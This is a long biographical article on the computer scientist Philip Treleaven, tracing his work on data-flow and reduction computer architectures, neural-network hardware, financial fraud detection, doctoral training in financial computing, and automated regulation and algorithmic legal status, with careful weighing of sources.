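# Philip Treleaven: from parallel computers to algorithm auditing

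## Education, parallel computers and neural computing, 1970s to 1990s

Philip Treleaven (born 1950) is a British computer scientist and a professor of computing at University College London (UCL). He first designed parallel computers, in which many processors work on a single task, and around 1990 turned to hardware and software for neural networks. He later moved into finance, where he worked on fraud detection and trading systems and directed a doctoral centre, and then into automated regulation and algorithm auditing.

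### Education and early posts

Treleaven comes from Cornwall and took an MSc and a PhD at the University of Manchester. Some biographical notes give his thesis title as *Data-Driven & Demand-Driven Computer Architecture*, which is almost identical to the title of a survey he published with two colleagues in 1982, several years into his next job. The online bibliography *Philip C. Treleaven* lists no doctoral thesis for him, although it has a category for them. Someone probably entered the survey's title as the thesis title by mistake.

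Treleaven next worked at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne. He co-wrote a June 1979 technical report from its Computing Laboratory, *A Concurrent Computer Architecture and a Ring based Implementation* (Farrell, Ghani and Treleavan, 1979), which misspelt his surname. *Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems* (Treleaven and Lima, 1982) gave Newcastle as both authors' address in August 1982. In a Newcastle doctoral thesis, *General Purpose Decentralised Computer Architecture*, Hopkins (1983) thanked Treleaven as a colleague in the university's Computer Architecture Research Group. A 1985 paper listed him at the University of Reading. Allowing for the usual delay in printing, this suggests he moved to UCL in about 1985 or later.

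### The case against the conventional computer

Nearly every computer of the time followed the design associated with the mathematician John von Neumann. In this design, known as control flow, one processor fetches instructions from one memory, and a counter steps through them in a set order. By 1983, Hopkins counted at least 20 research groups working on machines that dropped one or more parts of the design, and he gave three motives for their work.

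The obvious motive for building parallel computers was speed. Weather forecasting and wind-tunnel simulation needed more computing power than a single processor could supply, and physics limited how fast that processor could get. Another motive came from the functional and logic languages that computer scientists had begun to use. Programs in these languages state what to compute without fixing the order of the steps, so they ran inefficiently on hardware built around a fixed order. The last motive came from very large scale integration (VLSI), which packs great numbers of transistors onto one chip. Such chips work better with memory and processing close together, but the von Neumann design keeps them apart.

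### One expression on three machines

Treleaven and Hopkins classified the alternatives and, with David Brownbridge, expanded the classification into "Data-Driven and Demand-Driven Computer Architecture", a survey of about fifty pages published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 1982. The classification groups machines by what makes an instruction run. In a control-flow machine, an instruction runs when its turn comes; in a data-driven (or data-flow) machine, when its inputs have arrived; and in a demand-driven (or reduction) machine, when something else requests its result.

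If a = 3, b = 2, c = 7 and d = 3, then z = (a + b) × (c − d) should equal 20.

A conventional control-flow machine calculates (a + b) × (c − d) with three instructions, carried out one after another. The first adds a and b and stores the result, 5, in a temporary memory cell. The second subtracts d from c and stores 4 in another cell. The third fetches both numbers, multiplies them and stores 20. The subtraction does not depend on the addition, so the two could run at the same time, but the programmer has to arrange this. In the multi-thread version that Hopkins described, a FORK instruction starts a second thread of control, so that one processor can add while another subtracts. A JOIN instruction delays the multiplication until both threads have reached it, and one of the threads needs a GOTO to get there. These three additional instructions do no arithmetic and bring the total to six.

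The data-driven machine has no counter. Each instruction has slots for its inputs and a note of where to send its result. Values travel between instructions as packets called tokens. The addition and the subtraction start with their slots full, so they can run at the same time if two processors are free. Their results, 5 and 4, go directly into the two slots of the multiplication, which then runs. The calculation takes two steps, and the programmer has written nothing about parallelism.

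The demand-driven machine does nothing until z is needed. The multiplication then becomes active, but its operands are still unevaluated expressions, so it triggers the evaluation of (a + b) and (c − d) and waits. These two evaluations can run in parallel, or one after the other if there is only one processor. The process is called "reduction" because each expression is replaced by its value, so (3 + 2) × (7 − 3) becomes 5 × 4 and then 20.

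When z is needed, all three machines perform the same three operations, since a product needs both its factors. They differ when z is needed only under some condition. Suppose a program prints z only if a test succeeds, and the test fails. The demand-driven machine performs none of the operations. The data-driven machine may have already performed all three because their inputs were available; to prevent this, the program needs gates that hold back or discard the inputs until the test result is known. A control-flow program can jump past the three instructions, provided the programmer put the test first.

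Even reduction has this advantage only if expressions are evaluated in the right order. An "outermost" rule starts from the required result and works inwards. An "innermost" rule starts with expressions whose operands are already plain numbers, so it may compute unneeded results. Hopkins pointed out that some programs finish under the outermost rule but run forever under the innermost one.

The classification has a second dimension, which is how a value reaches the instructions that use it. The machine can copy the value into each instruction, or keep it in one place and give each instruction a reference to it. Suppose a is defined as 7 − 4 and two expressions use it. String reduction copies the definition into both and does the subtraction twice. Graph reduction points both to the same definition, does the subtraction once and shares the answer. Lazy evaluation combines this sharing with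 evaluation on demand, so the machine computes a value only if it is needed, and at most once. Hopkins set out the combinations of the two dimensions as follows.

| What makes an instruction run | Value copied to each user | Value shared by reference |
|---|---|---|
| Its turn in a sequence | – | Conventional and multi-thread control flow |
| Arrival of its inputs | Data flow | Parallel control flow |
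| Demand for its result | String reduction | Graph reduction |

(In parallel control flow, what arrives is a bare signal to proceed; the data stay in shared memory.)

Copying data avoids a memory access but creates more copies. Explicit tokens suit highly parallel programs but add unnecessary work to mostly sequential ones, where the next instruction is known without them. Shared memory also allows errors that data flow prevents. Hopkins gave the example of three instructions running at once: set a to 1, set a to 2, and set a to a − a. None of them alone can make a negative. But if the third reads a as 1, and the second then changes it to 2 before the third reads it again, the result is −1. A data-flow instruction receives all its inputs before it starts, so this error cannot occur.

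### The Newcastle designs

The three schemes had largely complementary strengths, so the Newcastle group tried to combine them. Treleaven himself had started closer to control flow than the survey's title suggests. Farrell and colleagues offered the generalised form of control in their 1979 machine as an alternative to data flow, and supported it with initial simulation results. The machine sent packets of work round a rotating ring to a set of independent units. Treleaven then suggested a hybrid of data flow and control flow. Hopkins and Paul Rautenbach did most to develop it, and other members of the group ran it on several cooperating microcomputers.

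Treleaven and Hopkins then proposed a more ambitious design in *A Recursive (VLSI) Computer Architecture* (1981). Its building block was a "computing element" with its own memory, processor and communications. Elements could join to form a larger computer, and a group of them was meant to behave like a single element. In Hopkins's later version, an address worked like a telephone number, a variable-length sequence whose meaning depended on the caller's location. The same machine was meant to run control-flow, data-flow and reduction programs, using each where it fitted best.

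Nobody could yet tell how good these machines were. In principle, any of them could compute whatever a conventional computer could, so the only real test was cost and speed. Hopkins conceded that data-flow and reduction machines had only reached the demonstration stage, and that his own group's designs were further behind. He therefore compared the machines as concepts, and the survey is best read the same way, as a description of what kinds of machine there could be and where each should do well.

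### Wires and switches

In 1985 Treleaven argued that designers of dense VLSI chips should use transistors freely and wires sparingly, because a transistor takes up very little room, while a long wire uses up area and delays the signal. He drew several design rules from this. A chip should have only a few kinds of simple cell, since a cell designed once can be repeated many times, and the cells should be laid out in a regular pattern. They should communicate with their neighbours to avoid long connections, and many of them should work at the same time. Each number brought onto the chip should be used as often as possible before it leaves.

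The last rule matters because it reduces the number of times a chip has to fetch data. Multiplying two tables of 100 by 100 numbers takes a million multiplications but has only 20,000 inputs, each used in 100 of them. A chip that fetched both operands for every multiplication would make two million fetches, while one that passed each number from cell to cell could need only 20,000.

These rules suit special-purpose chips very well, but they suit general-purpose data flow less well, since any instruction may send its result to any other, however far away. The recursive design's nested groups were one way to keep most of the traffic local.

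### Japan's Fifth Generation and European research

Work of this kind became a matter of industrial policy in October 1981, when Japan presented its Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo. The project aimed to build a new type of computer for artificial intelligence, using parallel hardware and logic programming. The proceedings, Moto-oka's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, open with a keynote on "knowledge information processing systems". Within a year, Treleaven and Lima published their account of the project in *Computer*, a magazine widely read by professionals.

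Treleaven later advised governments on such programmes. In his *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* he described himself as an adviser to ministers in a number of countries and, at the time of writing, to the European Commission on industrial policy. Biographical notes also list him as an adviser to ESPRIT, the Commission's information technology research programme. He also chaired the British Conservative Party in the Thames Valley.

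The report is more about organisation than machines. Before the Tokyo conference, Treleaven wrote, European companies and universities had very little contact even within one country, and almost none across borders. Firms often knew little about new concepts, and academic research was often purely theoretical. He believed the project's main effect outside Japan was to change how governments organised the research they funded. When asked what was most valuable about the project, he always named the planning process, in which Japan had brought its experts together, collected what the best people elsewhere knew, built a consensus and passed the result to industry.

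A guest editorial in the ICL Technical Journal (1987), published by the British computer manufacturer ICL, independently described the Japanese announcement as the trigger for a rush of programmes in the United States and Europe. The claim that these programmes then brought companies and universities together is Treleaven's own judgement, and he advised governments to run programmes of this kind.

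### Neural networks and genetic algorithms

By the end of the 1980s Treleaven had found a task that suited the chip-design rules better than general-purpose computing did. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A network repeats this operation in identical cells, and every neuron in a layer uses the same inputs. The wiring is again the difficulty, because linking each of 100 neurons to each of 100 others takes 10,000 connections. A designer can avoid most of the long wires by passing the inputs along a chain of cells, each of which stores its own weights and adds to its own sum.

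Two of the 1989 papers listed in *Philip C. Treleaven* are about neural computing, one on "neurocomputers", machines built to run neural networks, and the other on VLSI architectures for them. A 1991 paper is about GALATEA, a European neural-computing project. The 1993 papers deal with producing the hardware automatically. One describes a "generic neuron" as a framework for generating application-specific chips, another the synthesis of neural chips from high-level descriptions, and a third a processor with a reduced instruction set for simulating networks. Treleaven had already published a paper in 1984 on a system of many microcomputers with reduced instruction sets.

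He also worked on software alongside the chips. Several papers from 1993 are about environments that let programmers combine neural networks with expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules written by people. The combination is attractive because it adds rules that can be inspected to a network, which learns from examples but doesn't explain its results.

In 1994 he turned to genetic algorithms, with a general article on programming environments and a paper on one called GAME. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats. Most of that loop stays the same from one problem to the next, so a programming environment can supply it and leave the user to decide how to encode and score solutions.

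### What became of data-flow machines

The best evidence on whether data flow worked in practice comes from Manchester, where Treleaven had studied, though he did not co-write the paper that reported it. *The Manchester Prototype Dataflow Computer* (Gurd, Kirkham and Watson, 1985) described a machine that had been running since October 1981. Tokens circulated round a ring. A matching unit paired those bound for the same instruction, an instruction store supplied the operation, and a processing unit carried it out and sent new tokens back into the ring. Every token carried a tag, so that a value from the fifth pass through a loop could not be paired with one from the sixth.

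The machine ran fairly large programs at up to one to two million instructions a second, and it sped up well when a program had enough parallelism. But matching tokens took a lot of hardware. The matching unit had 16 memory boards with room for about a million waiting tokens, while a conventional processor largely avoids matching by taking the next instruction in line. Large data structures were also a problem, and the team was designing a separate store for them. Gurd and colleagues expected scepticism about data flow to last until somebody could show good performance figures.

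Commercially, the sceptics turned out to be right. Research in Britain had meanwhile moved on, and by 1987 the ICL Technical Journal was carrying papers on a parallel graph-reduction machine called GRIP and on another parallel project, Flagship, with Watson of the Manchester team among the authors. AcaWiki's *Dataflow Architectures*, a short commentary on a 1986 review of the field, states that data-flow machines never caught on explicitly but that many of their concepts live on in Tomasulo's algorithm. With this algorithm, an ordinary processor holds instructions back until their operands are ready and then runs them out of order, while the programmer still sees a sequential program. The ideas are related, but "live on" is slightly wrong, because Robert Tomasulo published the algorithm at IBM in 1967, before research on data-flow computers had properly got going.

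Biographical notes also credit Treleaven's early work with informing field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. There is a resemblance, since on such a chip (a + b) × (c − d) can become an adder and a subtractor side by side, both feeding a multiplier, which is the data-flow graph laid out in hardware. But this is weak evidence of influence, and the notes cite no designer who drew on his work. None of the titles in *Philip C. Treleaven* mentions reconfigurable chips, and the application-specific circuits he worked on in 1993 could not be reconfigured after manufacture. Without a citation, the claim is best treated as unsupported.

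## Financial computing and doctoral training at UCL, 1990s to 2020

### Neural networks in the City

By January 1994 Treleaven headed UCL's computer science department and was offering neural networks to firms in the City of London. *Smart technology predicts better* (Watts, 1994) reported that a student would spend two months on a firm's project for free. For larger clients, the department built a system, handed it over and trained their staff. Companies could also join an industry club for £10,000 to £15,000 a year, which bought them regular visits and news of relevant technology. At the time, Treleaven was also the Conservative candidate for the European Parliament in south-west London.

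Finance was an obvious market for neural networks because banks had long records of prices, loans and customers, and a network could find patterns in them without being told what to look for. The department built a demonstrator for BZW, the investment bank owned by Barclays, that tracked the FT-SE 100 share index. Treleaven said it performed 20 to 30 per cent better than the previous technology, but Watts did not report what Treleaven had measured. If it was forecasting error, the forecasts may still not have been profitable, since a model can have a smaller average error and still get the direction wrong on the days that matter.

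### Detecting insider dealing

Treleaven's profiles make a larger claim for this period. According to IFC Review's *Prof. Philip Treleaven*, his group was responsible for much of the early fraud detection technology and built the London Stock Exchange's first system for detecting insider dealing "twenty five years ago". Archax's *Professor Philip Treleaven* uses the same wording but gives twenty years, and FStech's *Speaker profile* gives twenty-five. These figures can't be used to date the system. The profiles also mention 12 (Archax), 16 (IFC Review) and 18 (FStech) years of trading research, which suggests that FStech's was written two years after IFC Review's, yet both give the same age for the system.

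*Insider trading blitz planned* (Eisenhammer, May 1996) reported that the Exchange would start installing the system that August. The supplier was SearchSpace, a small company that a group of UCL doctoral students had founded two and a half years earlier, which puts its start in late 1993. Konrad Feldman was one of the founders. The contract, worth several hundred thousand pounds, was the company's biggest so far.

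Neither Eisenhammer nor Gosling, in *Software to challenge the insider dealers*, mentions Treleaven. SearchSpace's founders did come from the university department he headed, and Watts had already named the Exchange among the institutions the department worked with. His group may well have supplied people and ideas, but SearchSpace built the system. The claim that the system was the first also needs qualifying, because the Exchange already had one that raised an alert when a price moved unusually. SearchSpace's may have been the first there to learn from the data.

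The old alerts were triggered by price movements, so they missed people who dealt ahead of an announcement without moving the share price. Richard Kilsby, the Exchange's director of market services, most wanted to catch these people. Staff could not check the trades by hand either. In *Intelligence systems for fraud detection*, Jason Kingdon of SearchSpace put the volume at an average of 35,000 trades a day, each with over 100 data fields, in more than 2,500 stocks and on behalf of millions of clients.

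SearchSpace's software therefore built a profile of normal behaviour for every share, sector and market user, then looked for departures from it. Suppose an account usually buys about £4,000 of bank shares at a time, with a standard deviation of £1,500, and one day buys £13,000 of shares in a small engineering company. That purchase is six standard deviations above the account's average. The same £13,000 would be trivial for a pension fund, so a single threshold for the whole market would not work.

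An unusual trade may still be innocent, for example if the client has inherited money. The system therefore also had to work out which company announcements were important and who had traded just before them. If a takeover bid for the engineering company arrives four days after the purchase, the trade deserves a closer look. The software was also meant to find dealing rings, in which several people, or one person with several accounts, split up a trade so that each part looks ordinary. Combining these signs reduces false alarms. A test that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of 35,000 daily trades would give investigators 350 innocent cases a day.

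SearchSpace ran three techniques side by side. Neural networks detect patterns well, but without showing the reasons for a conclusion. Fuzzy logic handles categories without sharp boundaries, so that a trade can be "large" to a degree. Genetic algorithms, which Treleaven's department was also studying, can search for explicit rules that fit the data, and Feldman told Gosling that such rules are transparent. An investigator can read a rule such as "large for this client, and within five days of an announcement" and disagree with it.

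Feldman said that the company could give the reasons for a suspicion and any mitigating circumstances, but that prosecution was up to others. Insider dealing was a criminal offence, so prosecutors had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Exchange was lobbying for a civil offence with the lower standard of "more likely than not", because Kilsby feared that better detection without better remedies would only increase frustration. Parliament created a civil regime for market abuse in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

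The first module, which monitored all deals and alerted regulators to possible breaches, did go live, as *London Stock Exchange Deploys Fuzzy Logic To Track Insider Trading* reported. Neither the press reports nor the profiles give the number of cases it led to. The company found other customers, and by the time of WatersTechnology's *Konrad Feldman, Chief Executive Officer, Searchspace*, it had won the contract for the surveillance system of a new electronic exchange in the United States.

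### Entrepreneurship and body scanning

Biographical notes credit Treleaven with introducing UCL's first course in technology entrepreneurship, in 1995, and with co-founding several start-ups. SearchSpace was already in business by that year. In 2024 he and Sumi Helal published "Venture Scientists and Technology Entrepreneurship" in *Computer*.

He also ran the UK National Sizing Survey, known as SizeUK, which biographical notes date to 2000. The survey measured 11,000 people with 3D body scanners and, according to the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge, took over 1.5 million measurements. Clothing companies could use these measurements to adjust their sizes to fit their customers and so reduce returns. In 2007 Treleaven and Jonathan Wells published an article on using such scanners in healthcare.

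### The doctoral centre

At the end of the 2000s the department's link with the City became a national training programme. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of university research, put £250 million into 44 new doctoral centres, at £5 million to £8 million each. Times Higher Education's notice *Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council* listed seven at UCL, including one in financial computing. London Business School's *Doctoral training centre in financial computing* (2008) describes a sixty-month grant starting on 12 June 2009, so it would have run to mid-2014.

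Treleaven directed the centre. Its partners were the London School of Economics (LSE), London Business School and, by the centre's own count, twenty financial institutions. UCL's *UK PhD Centre in Financial Computing* put the award at £7 million and named among the partners the banks Barclays, Citi, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Morgan Stanley and the investment managers Man Group and Aspect Capital. Students took a master's programme in the first year and spent the next three on an applied research project with one of the partners.

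EPSRC then funded a successor, the Centre for Doctoral Training in Financial Computing and Analytics, in a round of centres that opened in 2014. Imperial College London replaced London Business School as a partner of UCL and LSE. Students could choose from more than 90 academic supervisors, according to Imperial's *Centres for Doctoral Training*, and the centre had more than twenty partners in finance and industry. The pattern of study hardly changed. Imperial's *PhD Research in Mathematical Finance* describes four-year fellowships that began with a research master's degree.

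Systemic Risk Centre's *Philip Treleaven* describes placements in banks, funds and regulators, where students developed analytical methods and software. The centre's researchers worked with regulators on high-frequency trading, in which programs trade within fractions of a second, and on systemic risk, the danger that one failure will spread through the financial system. This brought Treleaven into regular contact with regulators, whose work he later proposed to automate.

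The published student numbers differ because most are for current PhD students and one is for PhD graduates. CUCaTS's *Philip Treleaven*, an undated profile, lists over 60 PhD students enrolled, with another 20 to 25 due in October. The Systemic Risk Centre gives over 70. In August 2017 the Stockholm School of Economics gave 80, plus 300 to 400 associated master's students. An intake of 20 to 25 a year on a four-year programme would produce about as many PhD students at one time. The figure of over 230 in biographical notes is for everyone who has graduated with a PhD. At the same intake, that is about ten years of students, so it must cover both grants, and it probably includes students at the partner universities.

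The centre drew on three universities and twenty companies, so it did not need many specialists in any one department, and its size is a poor guide to how many UCL itself employed. Nick Firoozye, a former bank strategist who teaches algorithmic trading at UCL, warns applicants in *Dr Nick Firoozye* that the university has almost no other professors working on the subject and no funding for PhD studentships in the area. He was writing in 2025, after the period of the grants, and about his own specialism.

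### The stages of an automated trade

Treleaven surveyed the centre's main subject, algorithmic trading, in two articles. He wrote "Algorithmic Trading" (2011) with Giuseppe Nuti, Mahnoosh Mirghaemi and Chaiyakorn Yingsaeree, and "Algorithmic Trading Review" (2013) with Michal Galas and Vidhi Lalchand. In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell financial assets, with some or all of the decisions automated. The 2011 article specifies how much is automated by dividing a trade into stages, each of which a person, a program or both can carry out. The 2013 article lists five stages.

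The program first collects prices, economic figures and perhaps news, and cleans them. If a company splits each share into two, the price halves overnight, and a program using uncorrected data would treat the drop as a crash.

Pre-trade analysis comes next and uses three models, which forecast the return on each asset, estimate the risk and estimate the cost of trading. At the signal stage, the program combines their results to select what to buy or sell, and when. If a share is forecast to rise by 0.5 per cent, and buying and later selling it would cost 0.2 per cent each time, the expected gain after costs is only 0.1 per cent. That may not be worth the risk, so the program may not trade even when the forecast is correct.

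Execution means carrying out the decision at a good price. A buy order for 100,000 shares, placed all at once, may push the price up, so the program splits it into small orders over the day. However, the price may also rise while the program waits. Brokers execute trades this way for clients, and banks and funds do it for themselves.

Post-trade analysis compares the price when the program decided to trade with the price it paid. If the price was 200p at the decision and the program paid 200.6p on average, the 100,000 shares cost £600 more than planned, or 0.3 per cent. The cost model had assumed 0.2 per cent, so it needs correcting before the next trade.

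### Koshiyama's trading research

Adriano Koshiyama, who later co-founded the auditing company Holistic AI, worked on the analysis and signal stages as a doctoral student at UCL. His thesis was *Applications of machine learning methods in financial markets* (2020). Firoozye lists Koshiyama among his PhD students, so Treleaven's documented connection with the research is as a co-author of the resulting papers.

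One of them deals with a basic difficulty in testing a trading strategy, which is that there is only one history to test it on. Anyone who tries enough settings on the same prices will find one that looks good by luck. Koshiyama, Firoozye and Treleaven (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Financial Trading Strategies Fine-Tuning and Combination*, tried to get round this by generating artificial histories. They trained two neural networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a made-up daily return, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a return is real. Both also see v, the returns of the previous 252 trading days, or about a year. The networks play the following game:

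min over G, max over D: E[log D(x | v)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z | v)))]

Here x is a real return and E is an average over many cases. The discriminator is trained to make the expression large by scoring real returns near 1 and fakes near 0. The generator can affect only the second term, and is trained to make that term small by producing fakes that the discriminator scores near 1. Because the noise changes every time, the generator can produce many different next days from the same past year.

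The artificial histories have two uses. A trader can test each setting of a strategy on a hundred of them and keep the one with the best average result. Or the trader can train a separate model on each history and average the forecasts. If B models each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1/B + ρ(B − 1)/B)

With 100 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is still about half the variance of a single model. With a correlation of 0.1, it falls to about a ninth. Beyond a certain number of models, making them more varied therefore helps much more than adding others.

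The team tested both uses on 579 assets, mostly shares, and kept the last 1,260 trading days, about five years, for the final comparison. The method worked about as well as established techniques for choosing settings. For combining models, the team compared it with the stationary bootstrap, which makes new histories by reshuffling blocks of the real one. The generated histories were useful mainly where the bootstrap had failed to beat the market. Koshiyama and colleagues therefore recommended the method as an addition to the trader's tools, but warned that a poor generator could hide real patterns or lead a model to learn patterns that never existed.

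Their method of choosing the generator has a further weakness. During training they saved many versions and kept the one whose daily returns were closest to the actual ones. That is an odd test for a generator meant to supply variety, because one that gave the expected return every day, with no randomness, would do better than one that matched the market's real spread. The artificial histories also stay close to the real one because each made-up day follows a year of real data. Koshiyama and colleagues pointed out that other measures could replace theirs, and later researchers have tried several. *Can GANs Learn the Stylized Facts of Financial Time Series?* (2024) lists the method beside newer ones, such as Tail-GAN, which trains its generator on measures of extreme loss.

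A second project addressed the shortage of data by pooling markets. In *QuantNet*, Koshiyama, Blumberg and colleagues (2020) gave each of 58 national share markets its own encoder and decoder, with one small layer shared by all the markets. The encoder summarises the market's recent returns, the shared layer adjusts the summary using patterns learned from all the markets, and the decoder turns the result into a signal between −1 (sell) and 1 (buy) for each share. They trained the system to maximise the Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) instead of forecasting accuracy. This avoids the problem with the BZW demonstrator, whose reported improvement had no stated connection to profit.

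On historical data for 3,103 assets, QuantNet's Sharpe ratio was 51 per cent higher than that of the best competing strategy, which buys recent winners and sells recent losers. It was only 15 per cent higher than that of a similar network trained on each market separately, which is the fairer measure of the benefit of pooling data across markets. An improvement of that size would raise a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 to 0.575. More strikingly, the encoders' summaries fell into recognisable regional groups, with Japan, Hong Kong, Korea and Singapore in one and several small European markets in another, although Koshiyama and colleagues had given the system no geographical information.

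## Automated regulation and the legal status of algorithms, 2015 to 2025

### From studying markets to automating their rules

Treleaven's work with regulators on trading risk led him to automated regulation. According to Archax, his group spent four years on high-frequency trading and systemic risk with the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms. A later profile in FStech gives the period as eight years and includes automating regulation in the work.

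The FCA had too many firms to watch. Treleaven and Batrinca (2017) pointed out in *Algorithmic Regulation* that it used to monitor 25,000 large and medium-sized firms and now had 21,000 small ones as well, with essentially the same resources. Firms found regulation expensive too. By one estimate, American banks had spent $24 billion and 61 million hours of staff time complying with the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the 2008 crisis. Regulators were also seen as asking for data speculatively and then not using it.

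Treleaven's answer was RegTech (regulatory technology), which carries out, checks or automates compliance with regulation. In *Financial regulation of FinTech* (2015), he called for an open-source platform for regulating financial technology firms, an international body to set standards, and a standard report format so that every firm labels the same figure in the same way. By 2017 he and Bogdan Batrinca, a research associate at UCL, had a larger plan modelled on algorithmic trading, in which firms' reports replaced market data and the regulator's rules replaced the trading model.

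The plan had five parts. An "intelligent regulatory advisor" would guide a new firm through the FCA's handbook and registration forms. In an interview for IBTimes UK's *Regtech*, Treleaven said that the program would draft the forms and a specialist lawyer would correct them. Automated monitoring would search social media for signs of financial abuse. Automated reporting would draw figures from a firm's accounting system. Policy modelling would simulate a new rule before it took effect, to catch rules that backfire. Treleaven and Batrinca thought that some proposals made after the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, might have made the financial system riskier. Automated regulation, the fifth and most ambitious part, would turn the rules into programs.

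Monitoring social media is cheap, but rivals can post false complaints, and customers who are cheated may never post anything. Regulators can use it to choose which firms to inspect, but they still have to carry out the inspections. A simulation of a new rule is only as reliable as its assumptions about how traders will react, which is usually what the regulator knows least about.

### A reporting rule that runs as a program

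Suppose a regulator wants lenders to report each month the total value of new home loans that exceed 90 per cent of the property's value. The regulator normally publishes the rule in English, with definitions. Each lender's lawyers then interpret the rule, and its programmers write a query to find the figure. Every lender repeats this work separately, and they don't always do it in the same way.

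In the automated version, the regulator also publishes the rule as a program:

total = sum of all new loans for which loan ÷ property value > 0.9

Each lender links "new loan", "loan" and "property value" to the right columns of its own database, and the program adds up the loans above the limit. If a lender made loans of £190,000, £180,000 and £150,000 on three homes worth £200,000 each, the ratios are 95, 90 and 75 per cent. Only the first is above the limit, so the program reports £190,000. The regulator can check the figure by running the same program on the loan records. To lower the limit to 85 per cent, the regulator changes one number, and the total for the same loans becomes £370,000.

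Somebody still has to decide what the rule's words mean. Suppose the second borrower added a £2,000 fee to the loan. If the fee counts, that loan is 91 per cent of the home's value, and under the original limit the total is £372,000 instead of £190,000. The rule's English text left this open, but the program must either count the fee or exclude it, so whoever writes the program makes a policy decision, perhaps without noticing. Regulators would therefore need to consult on the program as carefully as they do on the text.

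British regulators tested the idea in November 2017, when the FCA and the Bank of England held a two-week "TechSprint". According to the FCA's *Previous DRR Phases*, participants built a proof of concept for reporting rules that a computer could read and execute. *FCA takes next step towards model-driven, machine-readable regulation* (Hamblin, 2017) reports that about 100 developers from 30 organisations took part, with UCL as a partner. UCL was working with the bank Santander on SmartReg, a project to let the FCA check automatically whether firms were complying. Hamblin does not name Treleaven, but SmartReg closely resembles his plan, and Hamblin's report is independent evidence of UCL's part in the FCA's experiments.

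Two regulators and six firms then ran a pilot. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Terms of Reference* (2018) warned that the pilot was not an endorsement of machine-executable reporting. According to the FCA's *Digital regulatory reporting pilot phase 1 report*, the second phase still had to settle which reports suited the method, how to standardise firms' data and whether it was all worth the investment. In its *Open RegTech Strategic Initiative*, the open-source finance group FINOS invites banks and regulators to write reporting rules as shared code, which they can test before a change goes live. The group expects AI to speed up the drafting.

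Treleaven and Batrinca also wanted to keep firms' reports on a blockchain, a record that every participant holds a copy of. Its entries are stored in cryptographically linked blocks, which makes old entries very hard to change. They proposed writing the rules like smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement when its conditions are met, for example by paying a shipper when goods reach port. But the home-loan rule works without a blockchain. A blockchain can show that nobody has altered a report since the lender filed it, but not that the figures were right. Treleaven is also an adviser to Archax, an exchange for digital assets, which depend on blockchains.

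He was more cautious about programming languages, telling IBTimes UK that regulators did not need a new one and could use a restricted part of Python, in which a program states conditions and avoids changing stored values. Such programs are easier to verify mathematically and are close to the functional programs that his demand-driven machines of the 1980s were designed to run. In the same interview he praised Singapore's regulator for spreading experiments across the whole industry, complained that the European Union was hardly experimenting, and urged Britain to spend more.

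### Who coined "RegTech"?

Biographical notes credit Treleaven with coining the word, and so does IBTimes UK. But IBTimes UK also credits UCL with the Stock Exchange's insider-dealing system, which SearchSpace built, so it may simply have repeated what Treleaven or his profiles said. (It adds that the system's first run picked out seven people, five of whom later faced prosecution, a detail missing from the press reports of the 1990s.)

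There are other candidates. *Rethinking regulation*, published in June 2015 in the magazine of CISI, a professional body for the securities industry, named Nicole Anderson, chief executive of Fintech Circle Innovate. WatersTechnology's *Waters Wrap* named the FCA, based on a Google search.

All these accounts came after March 2015, when the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser's *FinTech Futures* devoted a chapter to RegTech. The Chancellor took up the subject in that month's Budget, according to the FCA's *Call for input on supporting the development and adopters of RegTech* (2016). The law firm Osborne Clarke quoted the government's phrase "so-called 'RegTech'" in *What is "RegTech" and how is the FCA encouraging new regulatory technologies?* (2015), but placed the announcement in the summer Budget.

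Treleaven was one of fifteen experts on the panel that drafted the evidence for *FinTech Futures*. The chapter has no named author, but it closely resembles his article of that year. Both begin by calling effective financial regulation crucial to the industry's future success, and both contain the phrase "'big data' regulatory online reporting and analytics". He probably drafted at least part of the chapter and so helped bring the word into official use.

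The evidence supports calling Treleaven an early user and promoter of the word, but not its inventor. A footnote to the word in the chapter cites a 2014 paper by Chris Brummer and Daniel Gorfine for the Milken Institute, an American think tank. That paper may be the source of the word or only of the idea. Treleaven and Batrinca referred readers to the government report for the term and did not claim to have coined it.

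### Jeremy Barnett and the case for artificial persons

Using programs to apply the law also raises the question of who is responsible when a program breaks it. Treleaven worked on this question with Jeremy Barnett, a regulatory barrister at Gough Square Chambers and part-time judge with a background in computing. UCL later made Barnett an honorary professor of algorithmic regulation. With Koshiyama, they published "Algorithms: Law and Regulation" in *Computer* in 2019. The three also presented the argument to lawyers in a guest post for the news site Legal Futures.

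They started with companies, which can legally own property, make contracts and go to court even though they are not human beings. A legal person therefore doesn't need a body or a mind.

Their next premise was that algorithms now do much that only people used to do. They said algorithmic systems made 70 to 80 per cent of US equity trades, and pointed to automated financial advisers, virtual assistants and driverless vehicles. Algorithms that learn can change their behaviour without anyone reprogramming them, which makes them very hard to test in advance.

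They then argued that the law did not properly provide for such systems. A court had decided that a program could not enter into a contract on an insurer's behalf. American automated advisers register with the securities regulator but do not fit the standard for human ones. A venture capital firm had reportedly given an algorithm a vote on its investments, while Britain was planning to require company directors to be "natural persons" (humans). The post cites the Companies Act 1986 for this rule, but the Act dates from 2006. Barnett and colleagues concluded that algorithms were emerging as artificial persons and would increasingly need testing, certification, insurance and legal status.

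The comparison with companies shows that the law could make an algorithm a legal person, but not that it should. Companies have legal personality because it lets investors pool their money and gives creditors a single body with assets to pursue. An algorithm has no assets unless somebody gives it some. "A status in law" can also mean much less than personhood. A car, for example, has a registration number, an annual test and compulsory insurance without being a legal person. Most of what Barnett and colleagues wanted for algorithms is similar to these requirements for cars.

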